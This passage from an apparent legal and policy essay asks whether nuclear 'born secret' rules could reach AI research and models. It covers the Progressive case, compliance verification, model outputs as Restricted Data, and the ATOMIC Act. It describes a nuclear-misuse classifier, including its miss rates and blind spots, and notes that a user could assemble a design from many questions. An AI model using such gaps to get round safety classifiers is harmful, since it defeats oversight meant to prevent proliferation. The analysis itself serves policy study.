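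The cloud provider's machines hold the company's training code, and some of the provider's engineers may be able to access it. If the law required approved buildings and cleared staff, the provider would be breaking it from the moment it took effect, and moving a large training run elsewhere could take months. Shutting the machines down would stop the work but leave the files on them. The law would therefore need to let existing data centres keep operating for a time under temporary security rules, even though this would leave the secrets in places the government considered unsafe.

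Most customers would notice little at first, because they send questions to the model and receive answers that do not normally reveal how the company trained it. Customers with closer ties to the company would have trouble. A bank that runs a copy of the model on its own computers, or a hospital that works with the company's engineers to adapt one, might need details that had become secret. The company might have to withdraw these services or offer simpler versions. Foreign governments and companies might also wonder whether an American agency could stop the next improvement to a product they depended on.

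Open-source releases would be the hardest to manage. A company cannot recall code that thousands of people have copied, and if any of it reveals a covered method, those people now possess a secret. Under the nuclear regulation, an unauthorised release does not declassify information, and a person with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or comment on the accuracy of suspected secrets in published work. Under a similar AI rule, an engineer who maintained a public training library might be unable to tell a stranger that his proposed correction was right, and an attentive reader could infer something from her sudden silence. An exemption for everything published before the law took effect would avoid most of these problems.

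The London office raises problems that Congress cannot solve alone. British researchers may have invented half of a method and may know all of it. An American statute can forbid the San Francisco office to send them anything new, but what they already know is in Britain. SILEX is a useful precedent because the United States and Australia had a cooperation agreement in place thirteen months before they classified the technology. A company with offices in five countries might need an agreement like this for each.

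Britain also has secrecy powers. If the London office applied for a patent, the British authorities could forbid the company from discussing the invention with investors, customers or foreign patent offices, as Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* explains. Withdrawing the application would not lift the restriction. The company might then have a method that two governments had restricted on different terms, and neither government could lift the other's restrictions.

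### Did private work survive because of the rule, or in spite of it?

On a favourable reading of the nuclear record, the government usually found a way to let useful private work continue. KMS fired its lasers and produced neutrons. SILEX moved from a small Australian company to a licensed American project, and the Energy Department agreed to sell it the raw material. Centrifuge research reopened to industry within about a decade. On this reading, the statute's absolute wording gave officials a strong negotiating position, and the terms they negotiated were often tolerable.

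The less favourable reading is that private work continued only with the government's consent and on its terms. The centrifuge companies stopped because an agency asked them to, and could return only after official policy changed. KMS began as an independent company and ended up depending on the department that controlled its secrets. SILEX needed two governments' permission to use its own process. Any companies that never started because their founders expected such treatment would not appear in the record.

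The second reading fits the evidence better. The surviving companies had something to bargain with. KMS had a physicist and a laser programme that the government found useful, and SILEX promised cheaper nuclear fuel, while Phillips had only a term paper. The secrecy may still have been justified, since a new way to enrich uranium can help a country build a bomb, and a government might reasonably insist on a say in who uses it.

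The largest AI companies would have strong bargaining power because the government already buys their products and would not want them to fail. A new company with one good idea might run out of money while waiting for permission. The permits could then protect the largest companies from competition, even if nobody in government intended this. The rules could reduce this danger by letting a company use its own method internally from the first day and by requiring the agency to decide on wider use within a fixed time. If the agency misses the deadline, it should compensate the company, since a large company can survive an uncompensated delay much longer than a small one.

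## Enforcing the rule against a publisher

An editor who wants to publish something has much less reason to do what officials ask than a company that needs a government permit, so the government may have to take the editor to court. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government prosecute people who pass on Restricted Data, or ask a judge to stop them beforehand.

### Crimes and injunctions

The main offence is communicating Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it also covers someone who worked the data out alone. The punishment depends on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Receiving the data is a separate offence, and the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* adds a lesser offence for insiders.

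| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a fine of $100,000, or both |
| Communicating, without intent | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in one of those ways | Ten years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both |
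| Receiving | Anyone | The same intent as in the first row | The same as in the first row |
| Disclosure by insiders | Present and former government employees, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient has no authorisation | A fine of $12,500 |

Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for the first three offences, and until 1969 the most serious could carry the death penalty. A subscriber who reads a secret in a magazine out of curiosity does not commit the offence of receiving it, because he does not intend to harm the country.

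The "reason to believe" requirement gives a publisher little protection, because any foreign government can buy a copy of a magazine. Once officials have warned an editor that an article would help other countries, he will also find it hard to argue that he had no reason to think so. The requirement gives more protection to a student who has no idea that her result matters.

The Act also lets the government intervene before publication. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the conduct, if the responsible agency judges that someone has broken the Act or is about to. The agency must then show the court that its judgment is right. This is easier than a prosecution, which requires persuading a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The FBI must investigate suspected crimes under the Act, according to the U.S. Code's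 *General provisions*, but only the Attorney General can bring a case.

### Why prosecutions are rare

Most people stop when officials ask them to, so few cases reach a prosecutor. The easiest cases to prosecute involve insiders who knew they were handling secrets. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data about submarine reactors, after selling it to an undercover FBI agent. The government has never tried a publisher for printing privately generated information.

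A trial could do more damage than the original disclosure. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the information is Restricted Data. If the defendant says his account is wrong or was already public, they may need a weapons scientist to explain which parts are correct and new. Even an indictment would suggest to foreign governments that the publication deserved their attention, whereas official silence would leave them unsure.

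In 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act, under which a judge in a criminal case can sometimes replace secret evidence with a summary. This works well enough when the secret is a side issue, such as an agent's name, but less well when the two sides disagree about whether the science itself is secret, because a summary without the science would leave out the material they are arguing about.

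Official confirmation that published information is correct might help a rival less in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a laboratory can test many training methods on a small model, while a bomb is hard for a government to test. But if a method helps only in very large models, a rival could learn from an indictment which expensive experiment to run.

### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. They hoped that explaining the hydrogen bomb to ordinary readers would start a more critical debate about it. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He had no security clearance and had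 never had access to classified documents on nuclear weapons.

He spent six months reading and asking questions. He visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees with the Energy Department's permission, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. In October 1978 he had Representative Ronald Dellums send the department questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. Someone may have revealed a secret to him, by accident or on purpose, so the article is not quite a clean test of what public sources can reveal.

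Day sent drafts to outside reviewers, including four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds. The four later wrote a book about the affair. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that they found serious technical errors in the draft and a couple of ideas that were new to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. The draft had no dimensions or other numbers, and a country starting from it would have needed a programme costing billions of dollars. They recommended extensive revision, partly because Morland could have criticised secrecy with far less detail about bombs.

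Most of the four saw no harm in publication. One of them, George Stanford, worried that the article would take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and perhaps prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique did not deter governments with the industry and desire to build such weapons, and that it mainly kept the American public ignorant.

The government learned of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had received the draft from Ron Siegel, a graduate student with a review copy. Rathjens telephoned the magazine to urge it not to publish. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. The editors then submitted the final version and asked the department to check its accuracy. DeVolpi and colleagues date the submission to early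 March 1979, but the judge, Warren (1979), found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that the copy arrived on February 27.

On March 2 officials told the editors that parts of the article were Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day. The local federal judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren temporarily banned publication, remarking that he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

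### The "born classified" argument

In a brief quoted in *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), the government's lawyers argued that some of the secret data might be Morland's "original work product" and would still be secret, so the government did not need to accuse him of stealing anything. They said that Congress had wanted to control sensitive information before officials could assess it, and that this was less surprising given that Congress was creating a government monopoly in 1946. That was a fair description of the 1946 law, but by 1979 private companies had been working in the field for a quarter of a century.

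The government also argued that publicly available facts could become secret when someone put them together. Goodale thought this would cover almost any discovery, because every invention combines known facts. He pointed out that the government could have used the same theory to stop the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips from publishing his bomb paper.

Goodale also doubted that the Act applied to publishing. The Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" the data but does not mention publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, a federal judge had held that "communicate" in a similar part of the Espionage Act did not cover newspapers, since Congress had used "publish" elsewhere in that law when it meant publishing. Goodale was not neutral, as an executive of the company that had won that case, but his argument was serious, and Warren dismissed it in a sentence.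 Anyone drafting a similar law could settle the question by stating whether it covers publication.

### Affidavits that the defendants could not read

Warren decided the case from sworn written statements, without letting either side's lawyers cross-examine the other's experts. The Secretaries of State and Defense and scientists from the weapons laboratories supplied statements for the government. The most impressive witness was Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe stated that the manuscript described the essential design of the weapon, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government programme knew that design.

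Theodore Postol, another of the Argonne reviewers, stated for the magazine that a competent physicist could derive the contents from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. But Postol had never worked on such weapons, and the defence had nobody with direct knowledge of them until Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, disputed the government's claims. Kidder knew the subject as well as most of the government's experts did, though he had also been campaigning for years to declassify some of the physics because it mattered to civilian fusion research.

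The court heard the most important evidence behind closed doors. The magazine's lawyers obtained Q clearances and could attend, but they were forbidden to tell their clients what they heard. Morland and the editors had refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Morland, the only person who could have explained exactly where each idea in the article came from, was therefore absent while the lawyers argued about it.

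Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts, but decided that this would only add more conflicting opinions. He may have been right, but without a panel or cross-examination, a judge with no scientific training had to choose between physicists by reading their statements. An AI case might offer more independent witnesses, because most people who understand frontier training work outside government, though many of them work for the defendant's competitors.

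### The prior-restraint tests and Warren's decision

A *prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before it is published, rather than punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed for a narrow exception, suggesting that in wartime the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

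Forty years later the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. The justices in the majority gave different reasons. The most often quoted test is Justice Potter Stewart's. He would allow a ban only if disclosure would "surely" do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan repeated this test in 1976 and emphasized "surely".

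Because the government wanted a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial, Warren also had to consider whether the government would probably win that trial and whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and to weigh the interests of both sides and the public. He issued the injunction on March 26, 1979.

He found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. Some of its facts had already appeared in scattered places, but selecting the right ones had taken skill. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". To show how long a simple oversight can last, he mentioned that French physicists in the late 1930s left an elementary step out of their account of a chain reaction,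 and colleagues in other countries took about a year to notice. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the ideas were not easy to find.

Warren then distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers. Those papers were historical, and the government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would damage national security. In this case the government also had a statute that specifically authorised an injunction, though Warren thought the danger would have justified one without it. He compared the article to a report of troop movements, because a nuclear war could begin without the warning that earlier wars had given. He saw no need for the public to have technical details to debate nuclear policy.

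His most influential argument concerned what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, which could not be reversed.

This is a sensible way to think about catastrophic risks, but it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. If a mistaken publication would be a million times worse than a mistaken ban, a judge who weighs each mistake by its likelihood should ban the article whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about one in a million. Stewart's test requires something close to certainty, however terrible the harm would be. Warren found that the article *could* help a country build the weapon faster, and the government claimed only a substantial increase in the risk of proliferation. Yet Warren concluded that the damage would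 be direct and immediate, even though he acknowledged that any country using the article would still have needed a large industry.

Warren did not want to be the judge who imposed the ban. He offered to send the dispute to five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which foresaw similar conflicts over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and thought they would be better settled outside court. Both sides had to agree to mediation by two o'clock that afternoon. They did not, and the injunction took effect.

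### Open shelves and published letters

The magazine soon had new evidence. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, had found a secret report on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Reviewers had declassified it by mistake. A second report had also been available there. The government agreed that one of the reports contained all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

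In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused. In his second opinion, Warren (1979) relied on a 1975 appeal court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. Newspapers print many rumours, and readers treat them as such until an official confirms them. He therefore gave little weight to recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and other publications, which only speculated about the concepts. He also held that a mistake by declassification reviewers did not count as official disclosure, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports.

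The distinction between rumour and confirmation makes sense for the newspaper articles. It is less convincing for the library reports, which came from a government weapons laboratory and were more authoritative than anything Morland could write. Anyone who visited the library in those years could have read them, so although Warren's ruling kept the information secret in law, it could not establish that it was still secret in practice.

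In April a group of Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that the government's own public statements in court had revealed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could otherwise have worked out from unclassified information. The Energy Department classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published it in full on June 13.

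A copy also reached Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had held a contest to see who could first design a hydrogen bomb that the department would classify. On August 27 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had deduced from public sources and accusing several government scientists of leaking secrets. He sent copies to newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained a temporary order against *The Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not cover, printed the letter on September 16.

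The government then asked the courts to drop its cases, saying there was no longer anything to protect. This explanation is a little odd, since Hansen had not seen Morland's article and his design was not as good as Morland's. The Progressive's editors believed that the government withdrew because it expected to lose on appeal. That may be partly true, but the editors had an obvious interest in thinking so, and nobody can test it.

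The appeal had been moving slowly. The appeals court had refused to expedite it because the magazine's own lawyers had waived that right, which Morland and the editors learned only from the court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the case was dismissed on October 1. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule can bind a private publisher. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

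An injunction blocked Morland's article for about six months, and the magazine then printed it in its November issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone involved. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings that examined the idea of information "classified at birth", but Congress did not amend the Act.

### What people concluded from the case

The government had more support than one might expect in a dispute over press freedom. *The Washington Post* urged the magazine not to publish. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. Many journalists feared that courts would side with the government and weaken the whole press's rights, and Goodale also thought it might be wiser not to fight the case to the end.

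Supporters of the injunction could reasonably argue that nobody had to prove secrecy would last for ever, because delaying the spread of hydrogen bombs by a few years might be worth a great deal. The officials had also asked the magazine to change only part of the article. Supporters could conclude from what followed that the law failed because the courts could restrain only one newspaper at a time, while copies of a letter could go to many. The department would also have had a stronger case if it had caught the Los Alamos error earlier.

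Morland drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He had argued in court that if the information was not already public, it should be, so that ordinary citizens could form their own opinions about nuclear weapons. He later believed that the article had contributed to a wave of protest that helped close the Rocky Flats weapons plant. Protest may have helped, but the plant's record of contamination gave people near Denver plenty of other reasons to want it closed. A better argument for his view is that the article has been in print since 1979, and experts still disagree about whether any other country has built a true hydrogen bomb since then. This is evidence against the worst fears about publication, though it may mostly reflect how difficult and expensive such weapons are to build.

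DeVolpi and colleagues took a more moderate position. They accepted that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technology, and two of them held clearances while helping the defence. They mainly objected that officials counted the benefits of secrecy and ignored the harm to public debate. Their example was the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers warned against it, but their report stayed secret until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues believed that public debate might have delayed the weapon and allowed an international ban, and that the Soviet Union would have had the idea anyway.

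No one knows whether the two governments would have agreed to a ban, but the example shows a harm of secrecy that Warren overlooked. He reasonably concluded that readers did not need the technical details in one article. In 1949, however, the public needed to know that a choice existed, and secrecy about the technology made it easier to hide that choice too. After the case, DeVolpi and colleagues gave the University of Chicago Libraries a copy of the unclassified file from the closed hearings, which historians can now read.

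The editors of *The Progressive* thought the cost of defending the case could easily have destroyed the magazine, and they relied on readers and outsiders to help pay for it. A university laboratory or a small AI company in the same position might give up, leaving the legality of the rule untested.

### Finding research that nobody has declared

Rathjens, and then the editors, sent Morland's article to the Energy Department, which had not found it through any system of its own. The department still had nine days before it needed to sue, because a monthly magazine takes time to print. An AI researcher can post a paper online in minutes, so an agency might learn of it at the same time as foreign laboratories. To stop her with an injunction, the agency would need to know about her work before she posted it.

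*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research, like the one Scher and his colleagues proposed earlier. An agency enforcing a secrecy law would also have to find people doing covered research without reporting it. Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups, but does not claim that all of them are ready or even desirable.

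| What the measures are for | Number | Examples | A limit that Scher acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | AI research has few physical signs apart from chips and data centres |
| Monitoring organisations that have declared their work | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, prepublication review, record-keeping | Inspectors must be able to trust the automated tools and confirm that they really ran |
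| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training code and training data | Inspectors can check only the chips they know about |
| Preventing the spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security for weights and unpublished methods | Security delays others but does not show what they are doing |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and that automated checks would work best for companies that have declared themselves. Several of his measures have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The treaty banning chemical weapons is a less encouraging precedent. It allows short-notice inspections that no member can refuse, but no government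 has ever requested one.

Enforcement is difficult mainly because a new idea may need very little hardware. Scher cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Developers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those are easier to notice. This would help an agency enforce a ban on building better models, but it would help less with a secrecy law, because someone can reveal a promising idea before anyone has tried it at scale.

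On the other hand, relatively few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI, and most people obey criminal laws. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The ban's effect would also depend on people knowing what the law forbids. AI systems that do research themselves could make the estimate wrong, since they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. However, monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

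Scher does not establish that governments could verify such restrictions, and says he is still uncertain how hard it would be. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A born-classified law would increase that danger, because officials could justify searching the computers of a student who did not know she had created a secret.

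## Whether existing nuclear law already reaches AI models

Legislators may not need a new statute if their only concern is that a chatbot might explain how to build a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act already forbids people to communicate Restricted Data, and the definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced it or how. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue that the Act may therefore cover an AI model's answers and, in some cases, the model itself.

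### From a magazine article to a model's answer

Zhang and Henderson infer that a model may be communicating Restricted Data if it explains how to build a nuclear bomb, even if it drew only on public sources, much as Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb would have done. They think the chance of liability is high, and add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to find out what its model produces. No court has yet applied the Atomic Energy Act to an AI model.

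The Department of Energy's rules support part of this argument. They apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. They define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and they let officials classify a compilation of facts because of what the facts reveal together. An AI model's answer on a screen easily fits these definitions.

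The same rules would be awkward to apply to a chatbot. They require a personal decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who could hardly review each of the millions of different answers a popular model can produce in a day. An answer containing a new and workable idea would need such a decision. An answer that repeats a fact officials have already classified may not, because the rules treat information as separate from the medium that contains it.

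Models also make things up. Read literally, "all data concerning" weapon design includes designs that would never work, and a developer without cleared staff cannot tell these from workable ones. The government presumably cares only about the workable designs, but it would not want to reveal which ones those are.

### Open and closed weights

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open weights, which anyone can download, and closed weights, which a company keeps on its own servers. If the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from open weights, they think the whole model, or perhaps only the weights that hold the information, may have been secret from the moment training encoded it. If the developer can prevent a closed model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only its outputs would be secret. The distinction makes practical sense because a company can filter a closed model's answers, but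 people who download weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

The Act makes no such distinction, since its definition of Restricted Data has no exception for well-guarded data. If open weights contain Restricted Data, identical weights on a company's server contain it too, and the company's uncleared engineers already have classified matter. A filter affects whether the company communicates the data, not whether the weights contain it. Zhang and Henderson describe current safeguards as fairly porous, so a closed model might not qualify for the more lenient treatment anyway.

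It might make more sense to distinguish what a model has stored from what it can derive. A model that can recite a leaked weapons document holds a copy of it, even if the copy is scattered through billions of numbers. A model that derives a design from ordinary physics is more like the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who used published books and papers that nobody had to restrict afterwards. Real models do some of both. Training also spreads knowledge across many weights, so a developer would struggle to identify the weights that held a secret, let alone withhold only those from the public. A court would also have to consider whether weights are speech.

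### Who communicates when a user asks?

The main offence in the U.S. Code applies only if someone who has a document, model or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data communicates, transmits or discloses it to another person. The Congress of 1946 surely meant a physical model, since the word appears in a list with sketches, photographs and instruments. The more general word "information" is more likely to cover a file of weights.

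An AI system cannot commit the offence, because it is not a legal person. The prosecution would have to identify a human being or a company that did the communicating, and who that is depends on how people use the model.

| Situation | Who may have communicated | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A user questions a model on a company's servers | The company, which runs the model and sends the answer | Nobody at the company may know that the answer exists |
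| A user questions downloaded weights on his own computer | The developer, when it released the weights | The answer itself never passes from one person to another |
| A user posts a model's answer online | The user | He may not know that the answer is correct or secret |
| An AI agent works out a design and saves it in a file that nobody opens | Probably nobody | The design may be Restricted Data, but no person has received it |

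The first situation is the most common and the most open to argument. The company's stronger defence is that a user who asks forty careful questions, discards the bad answers and combines the good ones has arguably created the design himself. The company could also compare itself to a telephone company, which isn't responsible for what its customers say, but the comparison is weak because an AI system composes new text instead of carrying other people's words.

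Zhang and Henderson also ask about AI systems that do research on their own. Such a system might search the literature, run calculations and arrive at something secret while working on another subject. The definition suggests that the result is secret even before anyone has read it. Officials could hardly expect the company to protect information it did not know it had.

### Whether a published warning supplies "reason to believe"

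A developer that meant no harm could still be guilty if it had reason to believe that someone would misuse the data. Zhang and Henderson think developers' own statements may show that they had such reason. They quote an October 2024 warning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that AI was getting substantially closer to posing real risks in cyber security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters.

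They also rely on how Judge Robert Warren treated the "reason to believe" requirement in the *Progressive* case. Once the government had shown that Morland's article could do harm, Warren appeared to assume that the publisher had reason to expect it. By analogy, if the government shows that a model reveals dangerous nuclear information, it might not need much more to show that the developer had reason to expect harm.

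This argument relies heavily on one case. Warren was ruling on a temporary ban, not a criminal charge. He was also considering a finished article, and officials had told the editors which parts they objected to. A model's developer would be held responsible for text that did not exist when it released the model. As Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, the ruling is not binding. The Supreme Court said in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that similar words in the Espionage Act required the government to show bad faith. That is hard to reconcile with inferring a defendant's state of mind from the danger of the information.

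A general warning is also weak evidence because the statute requires reason to believe that "such data *will* be utilized" to cause injury or secure a foreign advantage. A company that says models *might* soon pose nuclear risks has not said that this model will give a particular secret to a particular kind of user. The case would be much stronger if the company's own tests had shown the model giving weapon instructions, government experts had confirmed the danger, and the company had released the weights anyway.

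That discourages developers from testing their models and publishing the results, because doing so makes them easier to prosecute. Congress could avoid this by providing that test results and public warnings cannot, on their own, establish reason to believe. It might make an exception for a developer that ignored a specific written warning from the government.

### Whether federal law displaces state rules

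In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large models liable for certain critical harms, including mass casualties from nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that a model had helped someone create. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act might have displaced part of the bill even if he had signed it. Under field pre-emption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for federal law. Zhang and Henderson say the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information.

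The Act leaves the states more power than this suggests. Under Section 274, nothing in that section affects a state's power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. SB 1047 imposed liability after a disaster, which looks more like the damages in *Silkwood* than like a state secrecy rule. And the Atomic Energy Act is no reason to displace the bill's provisions on chemical and biological weapons.

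A state law could conflict directly with federal nuclear secrecy law. If a state required developers to test whether their models could design a bomb, an uncleared tester who obtained a design would have created Restricted Data. If the state also required the developer to publish the results, the developer might have to break one law to obey the other. A state could avoid most of this conflict by accepting confirmation that federal experts had done the nuclear tests.

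Congress could settle the matter by expressly displacing state AI laws, but its members have struggled to agree on this. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts that the House passed a broad moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but that it was "ultimately stripped out" of the final bill. Republicans tried again that November through a defence bill.

### Testing with the nuclear agency

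In practice the government has worked with developers. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The tests later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public does not know whether either model produced Restricted Data.

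That October President Joe Biden told the Energy Department to develop a way to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* called for systems that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. Private companies cannot run the classified tests alone, because they would have to know the secrets to recognise them in a model's answers.

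Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons, and that Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could use. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

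In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The errors were therefore all missed concerning prompts. Since these made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would still have had about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

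Even a small error rate matters because nuclear weapons seldom come up in ordinary use. In an invented example, 100 conversations in a million are concerning, and the classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

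This is a promising safeguard, but it does not identify Restricted Data. It looks for signs of misuse, so it could flag a worrying question that contains no secret and miss a physics student's polite question that leads the model to reveal one. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Zhang and Henderson want a clearer public process, because private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They recommend published thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy. These would have to be general enough not to reveal the secrets themselves.

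### The ATOMIC Act

A bill now before Congress would make this kind of testing a federal programme. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, are sponsoring U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. It was introduced as H.R. 9965 on July 27, 2026, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 9965 (119th)* (2026), a bill tracker, lists it in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

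Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, and developers would have to provide secure access and technical information. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, then annually for the rest of the seven-year programme. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, but Deseret News reports that it would also cover developers that use large amounts of computing power.

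The newspaper also reports that the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. This is almost certainly a mistake for 10^26 operations in total, because a rate that high would take roughly 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips. According to Congress Docket, a similar Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with far fewer operations than that. When asked about smaller developers, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said that testing the largest models would in effect test the smaller ones too, since many are trained on the larger models' answers. But a model can be trained on another's answers without acquiring its safeguards.

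The bill lists "the generation of restricted data" as one of its AI nuclear incidents. If Congress passed the bill, that wording would support Zhang and Henderson's view that a machine can produce such data, but it would not settle who had communicated the data or whether the weights were secret. Caprio described the programme as research and said any discussion of guardrails would come later.

### Nuclear content and AI methods

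Even on Zhang and Henderson's reading, the Atomic Energy Act gives the government no authority over AI methods as such. A better way of training language models falls under none of the Act's three subjects, even if the resulting model answers nuclear questions better. Similarly, the design of a fast computer is not Restricted Data just because weapons laboratories buy fast computers. The Act could cover a training set full of weapon designs, or software written to run an enrichment plant, but only because of the nuclear information in them.

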